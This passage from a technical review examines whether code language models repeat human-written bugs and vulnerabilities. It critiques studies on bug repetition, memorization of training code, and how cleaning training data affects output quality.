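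The two-to-one ratio that Jesse and colleagues found seems to depend heavily on the test. A CodeGen model with 350 million parameters wrote nearly twice as many bugs as fixes on the SStuBs, but 26 bugs and 30 fixes on Defects4J. That difference is too large to be chance. The two tests used different bug collections and scoring rules, so it isn't safe to claim that models in general write the bug twice as often as the fix, even for models of that time.

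### Slow fixes and helpful comments

Developers had also taken longer to fix the bugs that Davinci repeated. The median was 265 commits, compared with 106 where Davinci wrote the fix and 121 where it wrote neither the bug nor the fix. Jesse and colleagues suggest that bugs written by Codex might therefore last longer too. But these figures are for human bugs, and nobody measured how long Codex's bugs take to fix.

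The pattern has several possible explanations. A mistake that looks natural is easy for a reviewer to miss and for a model to predict. A bug that lasts longer has more time to spread to other projects, which would give the model more copies to learn from. Busy projects also accumulate commits quickly, so 265 commits could span a few weeks in one project and several years in another.

Jesse and colleagues then tried adding a comment above the bug, which lowered Davinci's ratio of bugs to fixes from 1.96 to 1.03. The ratio fell because the number of fixes more than doubled, to 5,149. The number of bugs also rose, from 4,452 to 5,329. Another model wrote the comments from the surrounding code and the fixed line, so they contained a hint that a programmer about to make the mistake wouldn't have.

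A programmer who misunderstands the task would write a comment that describes the wrong behavior. Jesse and colleagues also tested this case by generating comments from the buggy line.

| Comment in the prompt | Davinci: bugs | Davinci: fixes | Davinci: ratio | CodeGen 16B: ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4,452 | 2,267 | 1.96 | 1.30 |
| Describes the buggy line | 6,072 | 3,880 | 1.56 | 1.53 |
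| Describes the fixed line | 5,329 | 5,149 | 1.03 | 1.10 |

With a misleading comment, Davinci's ratio still improved, but the ratio got worse for every model in the CodeGen family and in PolyCoder, another open family. The difference between the last two rows is the effect of describing the right behavior instead of the wrong one. That effect is large for both models, which supports the idea that some of these mistakes come from missing information.

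### Why the repeat rate isn't an error rate

Comparing Davinci's 26% repeat rate with the figure of one SStuB per 1,600 lines would be misleading, because the 26% comes only from places where a programmer had made a mistake.

Suppose a million lines of code include 10,000 tricky ones, where a programmer goes wrong 5% of the time, and 990,000 easy ones, where the chance of a mistake is 1 in 8,000. The programmers make about 500 mistakes on the tricky lines and 124 on the easy ones, for a total of 624, or one per 1,600 lines. A second group of equally skilled programmers then writes the same code without seeing the first version. They also make about 624 mistakes, but only about 25 of them are in the places where the first group went wrong, nearly all on tricky lines.

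A researcher who tested the second group only at those 624 places would find a repeat rate of 4%, which is 64 times the true error rate. The researcher could equally well report that the second group "avoided" 96% of the bugs, but the two groups are equally accurate. The test would also miss about 600 of the second group's 624 mistakes, because they happened on lines that the first group got right.

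In general, let pᵢ be the chance that a person makes a mistake at place i, and qᵢ the chance that the model does. A place gets into a bug collection with a probability proportional to pᵢ, so the expected repeat rates at the collected places are

model: Σ pᵢqᵢ / Σ pᵢ

second person: Σ pᵢ² / Σ pᵢ.

The rate for the model depends on whether its mistakes fall in the same places as people's. If the two were unrelated, the model's repeat rate would simply be its average error rate. A model could then make as many mistakes as people do and still look excellent in this test, because its mistakes would be somewhere else. (The formulas treat a mistake at a given place as a single thing. In practice there are many ways to get a line wrong, so an exact repeat is even less likely by chance.)

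The experiments provide good evidence that models' mistakes overlap with programmers' mistakes. Davinci wrote the same wrong statement as the programmer in 26% of cases, which would be unlikely if their mistakes were unrelated. But copying, rate matching and shared difficulty would all produce such an overlap.

### "Not as bad as human developers"

Copilot repeated the original vulnerability in a third of cases, and Asare and colleagues concluded that it is "not as bad as human developers at introducing vulnerabilities". But the comparison favors Copilot, because the sample included only places where programmers had introduced a vulnerability. Any tool that didn't repeat every one would look better than the programmers, even a tool that wrote no code.

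Copilot's results should be compared with the rate at which other programmers would repeat the same mistakes, but none of the three groups measured that rate. Copilot did much worse than people at these places if the rate is 10%, but better if it's 50%. Asare and colleagues call for a study in which developers work on risky programming problems with and without such tools.

The programmers and the model also had different information. Asare and colleagues point out that the original developer may have known about other files that Copilot didn't have. But the place where the researchers cut off the code could help the model. One vulnerability was a condition that checked for one missing value when it should have checked for two. The prompt ended with the word `if`, so Copilot only had to complete a condition, and it wrote both checks. In another case, the programmer had forgotten a check.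 The prompt ended where the check should have been, with nothing to suggest that one was needed, and Copilot omitted it too.

This may partly explain the differences between types of weakness. Copilot tended to write the fix for null pointer errors, where a program uses a reference that points to nothing, but it never did for improper input validation. The numbers for each type are small, though.

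Guo and colleagues also tested GPT-4 on ordinary code. For each bug, they chose a similarly structured line that hadn't needed fixing, usually from the same file. GPT-4 wrote the correct line exactly in 29.9% of these cases, compared with 12.3% for the bug-prone lines. It wrote the buggy version of the bug-prone lines in another 10.8% of cases, so it matched one of the two recorded versions 23.1% of the time. Most of the gap between 29.9% and 12.3% therefore comes from GPT-4 writing the old bug instead of the fix, and the bug-prone lines were only somewhat harder to predict. This control doesn't provide an error rate for ordinary code, because a line that differs from the original may still work.

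### Scoring by text

That problem affects all three experiments. In the shop example, `free = not total < 50` is correct, but it doesn't count under exact-match scoring because it matches neither the bug nor the fix.

To check the effect of counting only exact matches, Jesse and colleagues read 401 of Davinci's unmatched completions. They judged 5% to be the fix written differently, 3% to be the bug written differently and 90% to be wrong in some other way. If those shares hold for all 10,180 unmatched completions, Davinci's totals rise to about 4,800 bugs and 2,750 fixes, and its ratio of bugs to fixes falls from 1.96 to 1.75. The same correction lowers CodeGen 16B's ratio from 1.30 to 1.15. Exact matching therefore exaggerated the ratio a little, though the correction is rough because the three readers agreed only moderately well.

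Guo and colleagues tried to include near-matches by measuring how similar each completion was to the buggy and fixed lines. Their score averages two measures. The first is the length of the longest sequence of characters the two lines share, in the same order but not necessarily side by side, divided by the length of the longer line. The second divides the number of single-character edits needed to turn one line into the other by that same length, then subtracts the result from 1. The correct line `free = not total < 50` scores 0.76 against the bug `free = total > 50` and 0.74 against the fix `free = total >= 50`, so the method would class it as close to the bug.

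Ten volunteers agreed with the method's classification in 84% of 300 cases, so it has some value. But a bug and its fix often differ by a character or two, so similarity is a poor way to tell whether another line behaves like the bug or the fix.

### An identical bug isn't proof of memorization

Guo and colleagues treat an identical bug as a sign that the model memorized it, but one of their own examples makes this doubtful. A programmer with two shapes, `p1` and `p2`, set `iterator2` using `p1.getPathIterator(null)` instead of `p2.getPathIterator(null)`, and GPT-3.5 made the same mistake. Anyone who copies the line for `iterator1` and forgets to change `p1` to `p2` will write this bug, and a model that has never seen the file could easily write it too.

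There is better evidence that GPT-4o had seen the Defects4J bugs or their fixes. It reproduced ordinary lines exactly 34% of the time, but on bug-prone lines it reproduced either the recorded bug or its fix 55% of the time. All the other models, including DeepSeek-R1, matched ordinary lines more often than bug-prone ones. Defects4J is a popular public benchmark, so many copies of its bugs and fixes are online.

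Guo and colleagues found similar evidence when they repeated the experiment with GPT-4o and the small open model Gemma-7B on ConDefects, a collection of bugs from October 2021 to September 2023. GPT-4o's share of identical bugs fell from 28% on Defects4J to 6% on ConDefects, while Gemma's rose from 3% to 6%. If the newer bugs were just harder to reproduce, Gemma's share should have fallen too. GPT-4o may therefore have memorized Defects4J in particular, in which case we can infer little from its 28% about how often it repeats bugs from other code. The evidence is indirect because the two collections differ in more than age. Confirming memorization would require searching the training data, as Al-Kaswan and colleagues did for the SStuBs with smaller models.

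Jesse and colleagues thought that Codex's training data would favor the fixes, since developers had fixed all of the SStuBs by February 2019 and OpenAI collected the data later. The original repositories would contain the fixes by then, but copies of the old versions often survive in other projects.

### Newer models

The completion experiments used models that programmers have since replaced. Nobody seems to have repeated them in the same form on the leading models of 2026, but two groups have tested AI agents at points in a codebase where people once introduced vulnerabilities.

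Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) built *SecureVibeBench* from commits in which programmers had introduced vulnerabilities. They used SZZ to find candidate commits, then ran a program that triggers the vulnerability on the versions before and after each one, keeping only commits where the vulnerability was absent before and present after. They started with 4,993 vulnerabilities and ended up with 105 tasks from 41 C and C++ projects. For each task, the agent got the project as it stood before the faulty commit and a description of what the programmer had set out to do, then wrote the whole change.

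The best combination in the main test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 running in the SWE-agent program, passed the functional tests in 46.7% of tasks. About half of that working code (23.8% of all tasks) also avoided the old vulnerability and triggered no new warnings from a security scanner. Some of the other half triggered a warning without repeating the human mistake, and Chen and colleagues found that about half of such warnings were false alarms.

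How often agents repeated the old vulnerability depended on its type. For CWE-122, a kind of buffer overflow that made up nearly half the tasks, about 10% of all solutions passed the functional tests but repeated the vulnerability. For CWE-120, another kind of buffer overflow, it was 33%. Solutions that failed the tests aren't counted as repeats, even if they contained the vulnerability, so the true rates may be higher.

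Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, tested models much closer to those of late 2026, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. They removed the code around 150 known vulnerabilities and asked agents to write it again from a description that never mentioned security. Hidden tests checked whether the code worked and whether an attack still succeeded. GPT-5.6 Sol's code worked in 89.1% of tasks but was also secure in only 24.7%. Claude Fable 5 did best, with code that was both working and secure in 25.1% of tasks.

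The 64% rate isn't comparable with Davinci's 26%, because Wu and colleagues deliberately favored difficult cases, with fixes that changed many lines and files in large projects. They also judged the code by what it did, so an agent could repeat a vulnerability with entirely different code. Most of the published vulnerabilities in their test are hard cases both because a person went wrong there and because the fix was complicated. The result shows that capable agents still leave many of these vulnerabilities in their code, but it doesn't measure how often they do so in general.

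Some of the failures looked like copying. Security experts read 20 failed attempts by each model and found that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol often reproduced the original project's code word for word, including the vulnerability. The agents had no internet access, and the researchers had removed the project's history, so long word-for-word passages are much better evidence of memorization than a single matching line. But memorization probably doesn't explain all the failures. The 35 Java cases were based on vulnerabilities from companies' own code, which presumably wasn't public, and the six models wrote working, secure code in only 18% of those attempts.

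Adding one sentence that asked for secure code raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score from 24.7% to 46.2%. Two other models gained 16 to 17 points, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro gained only one. A repeat rate therefore depends on the prompt as well as the model. Sun and colleagues' experiments with secure and insecure neighboring code likewise showed that the same model can do much better or worse at the same place in the code depending on what else it is given.

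### The missing experiment

To find out whether models repeat human bugs more often than people would, researchers would need to test both models and people at the places in code where someone once wrote a bug, and at ordinary places too.

Chen and colleagues' method is a good starting point because it recreates the situation in which the programmer made the mistake. Researchers using it would add ordinary commits from the same projects and years, matched for size and for the kind of code they change. They would need many of these commits, because if errors occur once in 1,600 lines, 10,000 ordinary lines would contain only about six. Sampling more heavily from code where mistakes are common, such as comparisons and input checks, would help, and the researchers could correct for this by weighting each result. If they tested one in every 100 lines of a certain kind, each error found there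 would count as 100.

Several programmers who had never seen the code would do the same tasks as the models, with the same files, description and tools. Some should know the project well, since the original author usually did. Each model would make many attempts at the settings people normally use, because sampling can make a shared mistake more or less frequent. Taking a vote among several attempts can't replace this, because when Guo and colleagues did so, about half of the completions that resembled either the buggy or the fixed version were still closer to the buggy one.

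The researchers would use tests to judge whether each attempt was correct. The tests would have to include one that fails on the old bug and others that catch different mistakes. The researchers would also have to check the tests against several correct solutions written in different ways.

Suppose the fresh programmers repeated 25% of the old bugs and the model repeated 26%, with similar error rates on ordinary code. Most likely, these places would be hard for anyone with that information. If the programmers repeated only 5% and the model matched them on ordinary code, something would be making the model repeat the recorded bugs in particular, and copying would be the first thing to check. If the model also did worse on ordinary code, it might just be worse at programming.

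## Does having seen a bug in training make the model repeat it?

Seeing a bug in training probably makes a model repeat it more often, but exposure can't be the whole explanation. Al-Kaswan and colleagues found that models repeated bugs most often after exposure to the buggy version alone, but also wrote more bugs than fixes when The Stack v2 contained neither the buggy nor the fixed version. However, only those particular passages of code were missing, so the models may have seen the same mistakes in other code.

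### Looking up a line in 68 terabytes

The Stack v2 takes up 68 terabytes, too much to search directly for thousands of snippets. Al-Kaswan and colleagues instead used a compressed index called a Data Portrait, which is only 90 gigabytes and fits in a server's memory. The index ignores spaces and line breaks, divides each file into consecutive chunks of 50 characters, and stores a fingerprint of each chunk in a structure called a Bloom filter. Checking the filter for a chunk is almost instant. The check never misses a chunk that is in the index, but it occasionally reports a match for one that isn't.

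To look up a snippet, the software checks every run of 50 characters in it. A snippet needs at least 99 characters (50 + 50 − 1) to guarantee that it contains a whole chunk, because a shorter one could straddle two chunks and contain neither in full. The line `free = total > 50` has 13 characters without its spaces, so it would need 43 characters of surrounding code on each side. Al-Kaswan and colleagues added code on both sides because, with only the code before the statement, the matching chunk might not have included any of the statement.

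| Versions found in The Stack v2 | Bug-fix pairs | Share | Mean commits before the fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 11,286 | 67% | 4,735 |
| Both | 2,169 | 13% | 9,328 |
| Only the fix | 2,335 | 14% | 6,373 |
| Only the bug | 1,109 | 7% | 14,152 |

Developers had fixed all of these bugs more than four years before the dataset's September 2023 cutoff, so most of the buggy versions in it presumably come from stale copies and forks. Bugs that lived longer had more time to spread this way, which may be why those in the last row had lived so long. Jesse and colleagues found medians of only 106 to 265 commits for the same collection, so the averages are much higher than the typical lifetime. A small number of bugs in very busy projects must account for most of the difference.

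### How padding weakens the labels

A matching chunk may not include the part of the statement that is wrong. In the delivery example, a chunk could start at any of 50 positions in the padded snippet. In five of them, it would end before the `>` and `>=` versions differ, so it would match both the bug and the fix. The problem is worse for longer statements. If a statement has 49 characters and only the last one is wrong, nearly half of the positions would miss it. Some of the pairs labeled "both" may therefore have only one version in the data.

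(The paper gives the minimum overlap between the chunk and a statement of L characters as (99 − L)/2, but that is the amount of padding on each side. The minimum is really about L/2.)

Padding can also hide exposure. Because the chunk includes so much surrounding code, the index won't find the same statement in a different setting, or even in the same file after somebody renamed a variable on the line above. The code for a thousand other online shops could contain `free = total > 50`, and the pair would still count as unseen. The index shows only that a particular passage is missing, which is not enough to support Al-Kaswan and colleagues' description of most of the pairs as "genuinely unseen code patterns".

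The index's false positive rate of 0.1% may also matter. If that is the rate for a single lookup, as is usual for Bloom filters, a 99-character snippet, which needs 50 lookups, has about a 5% chance of a false match. Several hundred of the 1,109 pairs in the "only the bug" group could then be unseen pairs. Random errors like these would make the groups look more alike, so the true effect of exposure could be larger than the measured one.

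### More bugs after exposure, but few more fixes

Al-Kaswan and colleagues tested three sizes of StarCoder2 and two other small open models, Mellum-4B and SmolLM3. Each model received up to 2,048 tokens of the code before the statement and generated five completions at a temperature of 0.8. The researchers counted how many pairs had at least one completion that matched the bug and none that matched the fix, and how many had the reverse.

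Every model produced more bugs than fixes, whether its training data contained only the bug, only the fix, both, or neither. The bug rate was highest when the data contained only the bug and lowest when it contained neither version. Including only the fix had a much weaker effect than including only the bug. It slightly raised the share of fixes from StarCoder2 and made almost no difference to SmolLM3. When both versions were in the data, StarCoder2 repeated the bug about as often as when only the bug was. The results were very similar for all three sizes of StarCoder2, from 3 billion to 15 billion parameters.

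This isn't what we would expect if models simply wrote whichever version they had seen, because The Stack v2 contained 27% of the fixes and only 19% of the bugs. However, the labels don't reflect how many copies of each snippet there were, and some appeared dozens or hundreds of times.

It is also hard to tell how much of the difference between the groups came from exposure. The bugs in the "only the bug" group had lasted three times as long, on average, as those in the unseen group. Like the long-lived bugs that Codex repeated, these may be easy to predict whether or not the model has seen them. A fairer comparison would match each seen bug with an unseen one of the same type and a similar lifetime. Training the same model with and without the buggy files would be better still.

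### Why some scores favor the fix

Al-Kaswan and colleagues also gave the models the buggy and fixed versions of each statement, recorded the probability of every token, and summarized these probabilities as several scores. For StarCoder2-7B, the table shows how often each score was better for the fix than for the bug.

| Score | Only the fix seen | Only the bug seen | Neither seen |
|---|---|---|---|
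| Lowest token probability | 68% | 78% | 76% |
| Geometric mean | 62% | 44% | 57% |
| Arithmetic mean | 60% | 38% | 54% |

The two averages tend to be higher for whichever version was in the training data. The lowest probability is higher for the fix in every group, although the model writes the bug more often. Al-Kaswan and colleagues conclude that the model "knows" the fix should be more probable but that sampling can still produce the bug.

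A simpler explanation is that the table gives every pair equal weight, whereas exact matches come mainly from pairs where the model is confident about what to write. Suppose that for each of three pairs, a model has a 2% chance of writing the fix and a 1% chance of writing the bug, while for a fourth pair it has a 10% chance of writing the fix and a 50% chance of writing the bug. The fix is more likely in three of the four pairs, but one attempt at each pair would produce an average of 0.53 bugs and 0.16 fixes. Repeating the comparison with only the pairs where the model wrote one of the two versions would test this.

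The lowest probability is also an odd measure of what a model would write, since the chance of writing a whole statement is the product of all its token probabilities. The fix even scores higher on it more often after the model has seen the bug than after it has seen the fix. Length may explain this, since a longer statement has more chances to include an unlikely token. The fix was the longer version in 59% of the pairs where the model had seen only the fix, compared with 48% where it had seen only the bug.

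(The paper reports that Mellum-4B's perplexity favored the fix even when only the bug was seen. But perplexity is just 1 divided by the geometric mean, so the two scores must always agree, and here they don't. The perplexity figures are identical to those for the "both" and "neither" groups, so they were probably copied there by mistake.)

Exposure had an especially clear effect when the bug was a wrong number. When Mellum-4B had seen only the correct number, the geometric mean favored the fix in 87 pairs and the bug in 31. When it had seen only the wrong number, the geometric mean favored the fix in 56 pairs and the bug in 102. Copying would explain this, because nearby code often gives no clue to the right value for something like a time limit. When the bug was a wrong operator, the scores favored the fix whichever version the model had seen.

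### Memory or a good guess?

The usual test for memorization gives a model the first 50 tokens of a 100-token passage from its training data and checks whether it writes the other 50 exactly (*Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, 2026). The median SStuB is only half as long as that continuation, so a chance match is more likely.

Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, measured how misleading short matches can be. They tested OLMo 2 32B, a language model with public training data, on Wikipedia passages from that data and on similar passages from after its cutoff. The model predicted the next 10 tokens exactly for 7.54% of the training passages and 1.84% of the new ones. It couldn't have memorized the new ones, so about a quarter of its apparent memorization was just good prediction.

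Their solution is to compare each suspected case with similar text that the model can't have seen. If k of N unseen passages are at least as probable as the suspected one, then

p = (k + 1) / (N + 1).

With 999 unseen passages, four of which are as probable as the suspected one, p is 0.005. An unseen passage would rarely rank this high, so this is strong evidence of memorization. The comparison works only if the unseen passages are similar to the suspected one. For bugs, the best controls would be mistakes of the same kind in code written after the model's training data ended. The 11,286 unseen pairs from the SStuB experiment are only a rough substitute, because those bugs were shorter-lived and some of the same statements may appear elsewhere in the training data.

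Cooper and colleagues also count a passage as seen if the training data contained a near-duplicate. That is reasonable for privacy or copyright, where one changed character makes little difference, but a bug and its fix may differ by only one character. A test that allows even a single edit would count `>` as seen when the training data contained only `>=`.

### What code models memorize

Early work on memorization in code models was mainly about privacy and copyright. For *Unveiling Memorization in Code Models* (2024), Yang, Zhao and colleagues used CodeParrot, a Python model with 1.5 billion parameters, to generate 20,000 pieces of code without a prompt. These contained 40,125 different passages of at least six lines that also appeared word for word in the training data. Much of this was boilerplate, and in a sample of 381 passages, 216 included license or copyright text. When the prompt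 was the first line of a function, which is closer to how programmers use these models, more of the copied text was program logic.

Passages that appeared more often in the training data also appeared more often in the output, with a rank correlation of 0.80. Yang and colleagues give one example of a copied passage that was insecure, a database query open to SQL injection, but they didn't count how many of the memorized passages were insecure. They did find 914 email addresses, 25 IP addresses and 25 secret keys that matched the training data exactly. A long random key is much better evidence of memorization than a common bug, because no model could guess it.

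How much training code a model can reproduce depends on the model's size as well as on how often the code was repeated. Al-Kaswan, Izadi and van Deursen (2024), in *Traces of Memorisation in Large Language Models for Code*, tested the CodeGen models on 1,000 passages of Python. The largest model, with 16 billion parameters, correctly continued 47% of them from a 50-token prompt, and the smallest, with 350 million, continued 10%. The passages all came from files with at least five copies on GitHub, and another CodeGen model could already continue each of them from a longer prompt, so the 47% doesn't show how much of its whole training data the largest model had memorized.

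They also found that later training weakens earlier memories without erasing them. A 16-billion-parameter CodeGen model trained mainly on English text could continue 78% of preselected English passages. After further training on several programming languages and then on Python, it could continue only 22%. The leading models of late 2026 go through several more stages of training, so they may have lost some, but not necessarily all, of what they memorized early on.

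A model that saw a file in training has not necessarily memorized it. Ramos, Canelas and colleagues (2024), in *Are Large Language Models Memorizing Bug Benchmarks?*, tested models on repaired files from Defects4J and other public bug collections. An older CodeGen model correctly predicted 82% of the five-token sequences in the Defects4J files, 34 percentage points more than in new Java projects. In one case, it reproduced the rest of a known fix word for word, including the comments. Llama 3.1, a newer model trained on far more text, did about equally well on old and new code. That fits with less memorization of individual files, but newer models still memorize some code. Wu and colleagues found long word-for-word copies of vulnerable projects in the output of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

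Catal, Rani and Gall (2025), in *Towards Privacy-Preserving Code Generation*, further trained six code models on 25 recent Python projects. They ignored code that a model could already reproduce before this training. The models were more likely to memorize simple snippets and frequent ones, with an odds ratio of 8.91 for frequency among types of code. *Extracting alignment data in open models* (2025) cites work that challenges the idea that only exact repetition causes memorization. If that work is right, slightly different copies of the same buggy file could together make a model more likely to memorize the bug.

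Catal and colleagues also tried differential privacy, which limits how much any one training example can change the model and adds random noise. Even their weakest setting almost eliminated memorization of import statements and reduced it by about 70% for licenses. It reduced memorization of conditions and loops, where a mistake like the delivery bug occurs, by only about 20%. The method also isn't designed to stop a model from learning something that appears in thousands of examples, so it wouldn't help much against a widespread mistake.

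### The same logic in different words

A search for identical text will miss a function that a model has copied and rewritten. Meeus, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models*, looked for these cases by running the code. They compared models from before and after a stage of training that included particular functions, giving each model the start of a function to complete. An AI agent then ran the original function and the completions on about ten inputs and compared their behavior.

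A function counted as memorized in this sense if the later model's version matched its behavior on at least 80% of the inputs but had clearly different text, and the earlier model's version didn't match its behavior. Between 0.3% and 3.4% of the functions met this definition, depending on the model and dataset. Another 0.3% to 1.0% were near-verbatim copies that only the later model produced. The rates were 20% to 70% higher for the 32-billion-parameter version of OLMo 3 than for the 7-billion-parameter one. Functions with many similar variants in the training data were also more likely to be memorized.

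OLMo 3 32B wrote near-verbatim copies of 1.6% of one set of Python functions after training on them, but it had already done so for 1.2% before that training. Without the earlier test, the full 1.6% could have been attributed to the later stage. The model may have memorized some of the earlier matches from similar code in its previous training, so the comparison measures only what the later stage added.

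Meeus and colleagues were interested in trade secrets and chose functions with distinctive logic, so their rates may not apply to ordinary code. They also didn't look for bugs, and their test would often miss the difference between a bug and its fix. For example, `total > 50` and `total >= 50` give the same answer for every order except one of exactly 50 euros, so the test would count either version as a copy of the other. The results show that a model can learn a function's logic and write it in another form, so exact matching could miss some inherited bugs. They don't show how often the model also reproduces the function's bugs.

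### One flaw in 1,756 projects

A mistake can become so common that no single copy of it matters much. In *Eradicating the Unseen*, Akhoundali, Hamidi and colleagues (2025) traced one example, a few lines of JavaScript for sending a website's files to visitors. The code has a path traversal flaw (CWE-22) that lets an attacker read files outside the folder meant to be public.

The oldest copy they found was a snippet posted on GitHub in 2010. In 2012 a commenter warned that it was vulnerable. Others raised the problem in 2014 and 2018, and each time another developer insisted that the code was safe. The usual test was misleading because web browsers tidy up addresses before sending them, which hides the flaw.

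Meanwhile, the code spread to Mozilla's community documentation, where it appeared by 2015 and wasn't corrected until 2022. In late 2015 it reached the programming forum Stack Overflow, on a page that has since had more than 758,000 views. Several programming courses also taught it. Akhoundali and colleagues searched about 40,000 GitHub projects that used the relevant functions, ran the suspicious ones in isolation, and confirmed that 1,756 were exploitable. They sent full reports to 464 projects, of which 63 fixed the flaw. Removing exact copies from a training set wouldn't get rid of the mistake, because it appears with different variable names and in different styles.

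They then asked several chatbots to write the same kind of file server without using other people's libraries. The chatbots made 80 attempts at each task.

| Request | Vulnerable |
|---|---|
| Write a file server | 95% |
| Make that server secure | 52.5% |
| Write a secure file server | 70% |

The chatbots included GPT-3.5, which never produced a secure version, so these percentages don't apply to the leading models of late 2026. Still, asking the chatbots for secure code wasn't enough to avoid a mistake that had been publicly known for more than a decade.

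Akhoundali and colleagues conclude that the chatbots had learned the vulnerable pattern. That is plausible, but the chatbots weren't necessarily reproducing the 2010 snippet. The test checked whether an attack worked, not whether the text matched, so two completely different programs could count as vulnerable. The flawed version is also the obvious way to write such a server, and a programmer who had never seen it might make the same mistake. The researchers don't know which sources the chatbots had trained on, or whether the tutorials had more influence than the projects that copied them.

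Researchers could test whether the flaw's popularity matters by asking models to write the same server in programming languages where the vulnerable example never caught on. If models made the mistake just as often in those languages, the task itself would be the more likely cause. A much lower rate would suggest that the mistake comes from the widespread JavaScript examples.

A comparison with other forum answers also suggests that models can make the same kinds of mistakes as people without copying their code. Hamer, d'Amorim and Williams (2024), in *Just another copy and paste?*, gave GPT-3.5 security-related Java questions from Stack Overflow and compared 108 of its code snippets with 108 from human answers. GitHub's CodeQL scanner flagged 248 vulnerabilities in the model's code and 302 in the human code. The most common types were the same, in the same order, with weak encryption and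 hashing first. But when the researchers counted each type once per snippet, only 25% of the vulnerabilities appeared in both the human answer and the model's answer to the same question.

If GPT-3.5 had mostly been repeating those answers, the overlap should have been much larger. The similar mix of weaknesses could come from what the model learned across many examples, or from the questions themselves. Someone who asks how to use an outdated encryption method, for example, will often get an answer that uses it.

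## Do error rates in the output follow error rates in the training data?

Error rates in the output partly follow those in the training data. When researchers removed one kind of flaw from a model's training data, the model usually produced that flaw less often but didn't stop producing it. Only some of the error rates in the output were close to those in the data. Most of these experiments used small models that had already been pretrained, and the largest experiment counted patterns flagged by a tool rather than confirmed bugs.

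### Removing 220,000 functions

In *Quality In, Quality Out*, Improta, Tufano and colleagues (2025) took 5.5 million Python functions with programmer-written descriptions from The Stack, the predecessor of The Stack v2. They used 4.4 million for training and kept 551,641 for testing. Semgrep, a tool that searches code for suspicious patterns without running it, flagged 4.98% of the training functions. Another 0.84% had syntax errors, so Python can't run them.

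They fine-tuned one copy of DeepSeek-Coder, an open model with 1.3 billion parameters, on all the training functions, and a second copy on the 4.2 million functions left after they removed the flagged and broken ones. Both copies and the original model then wrote the test functions from their descriptions and first lines.

| Who wrote the functions | Flagged by Semgrep | Syntax errors |
|---|---|---|
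| People (training set) | 4.98% | 0.84% |
| Model before fine-tuning | 7.09% | 15.45% |
| Model fine-tuned on everything | 5.85% | 7.13% |
| Model fine-tuned on cleaned functions | 2.16% | 6.68% |

The error rates can be compared directly here because the training and test functions came from the same collection. Cleaning the training data reduced the share of flagged functions by 63%. It had almost no effect on whether the code worked, since the two fine-tuned models solved 51% and 50% of the HumanEval exercises. In one case, given the same description, the first model used the outdated `md5` function and the second used the safer `sha256`.

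(The paper also says that the odds of a flagged function were six times higher without cleaning. That figure is based only on test functions where Semgrep flagged one model's version and not the other's. Overall, flagged functions were 2.7 times as common.)

The model fine-tuned on the full dataset made syntax errors more than eight times as often as they appeared in its training data. Removing every broken function from that data lowered the rate by less than half a percentage point. Improta and colleagues trained only one model on each dataset, so a difference this small could come from chance variation between training runs. The high rate probably has little to do with human mistakes. A programmer who makes a syntax error usually gets an error message and fixes it before committing, while these models got no such feedback on what they wrote.

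### Do the rates match for each type of issue?

The figures 4.98% and 5.85% are close partly by coincidence. Improta and colleagues report the total number of issues and each type's share, so we can calculate the number of each type per 1,000 functions.

| Type of issue | Human training code | Model trained on everything | Model trained on cleaned code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best practice | 37 | 33 | 8 |
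| Security | 14 | 9 | 5 |
| Maintainability | 14 | 87 | 25 |
| Correctness | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| All issues | 70 | 133 | 41 |

(The first column is approximate. The paper describes some of its percentages as shares of flagged functions, but they add up to about 100%, so the table treats them as shares of issues. The other reading would lower that column by about 30%.)

The model trained on all the data produced code with somewhat fewer best-practice, security and correctness issues than human code. It had about six times as many maintainability issues, mostly because it left the parentheses off function calls and wrote conditions where both branches did the same thing. Before fine-tuning, the model had about 50 maintainability issues per 1,000 functions. Fine-tuning on human code, which had only 14, raised this to 87, further from the rate in the training data. Some of the increase may come from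 functions with many issues each, since flagged functions averaged 2.3 issues in the model's code and 1.4 in human code.

The missing parentheses may not always be a mistake. The line `return self.is_ready` is wrong if `is_ready` is a function that the programmer meant to call, but it's fine if `is_ready` is a stored value. Scanning one function often isn't enough to determine which case applies.

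Cleaning the data reduced best-practice issues by 75% and maintainability issues by 71%, but security issues by only 45% and correctness issues by about a third. The two types closest to what this report calls bugs therefore fell least. The most common best-practice issue was opening a text file without stating its encoding, which often does no harm. Two of the researchers checked 400 of the issues by hand and judged nearly 98% to be genuine matches for Semgrep's rules, but a genuine match can be as minor as an unstated encoding.

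### Where the remaining issues come from

Semgrep flagged none of the cleaned functions, so a model that only matched their error rate would produce no flagged output. The remaining 2.16% could have come from earlier training, because DeepSeek had already trained the model on 2 trillion tokens, mostly code, that outsiders can't check for flaws. Part of it could also come from shared difficulty, since some descriptions may lead both people and models to write insecure code. Training a model from scratch on cleaned code would help separate these explanations, but Improta and colleagues didn't do this.

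Earlier training also makes the first result harder to interpret. The model already wrote flagged functions 7.09% of the time before it trained on the 4.4 million functions, so we can't tell how much of the 5.85% came from those functions and how much came from earlier training.

Another problem is that the score may overstate the improvement when Semgrep is used both to clean the data and to score the output. Suppose Semgrep recognizes one way of building an unsafe database query and misses another. Removing the first from the training data might lead the model to use the second more often, which would improve the score but leave the code just as easy to attack. A second tool, or tests that try to exploit the code, would show how much of the improvement is real.

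An experiment by Mou, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Can You Really Trust Code Copilots?*, suggests that training on more secure code can make a model's output more secure. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B, a general language model, on programs that another model had judged secure. On 54 short programming tasks, the share of answers that the same judge rated secure rose from 42.6% to 63.0%. After fine-tuning on ordinary code that nobody had checked for security, the share was 40.7%.

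On CyberSecEval, a security test from another group, the order was reversed, assuming that a higher score means more secure code, as it does in the rest of the comparison. The original model scored 23.4%, the one trained on vetted code 26.3%, and the one trained on unvetted code 29.1%. The vetted programs also resembled the first test more, because Mou and colleagues generated them by expanding the same kind of task. Much of the 20-point gain may therefore reflect familiarity with the tasks or the judge's preferences.

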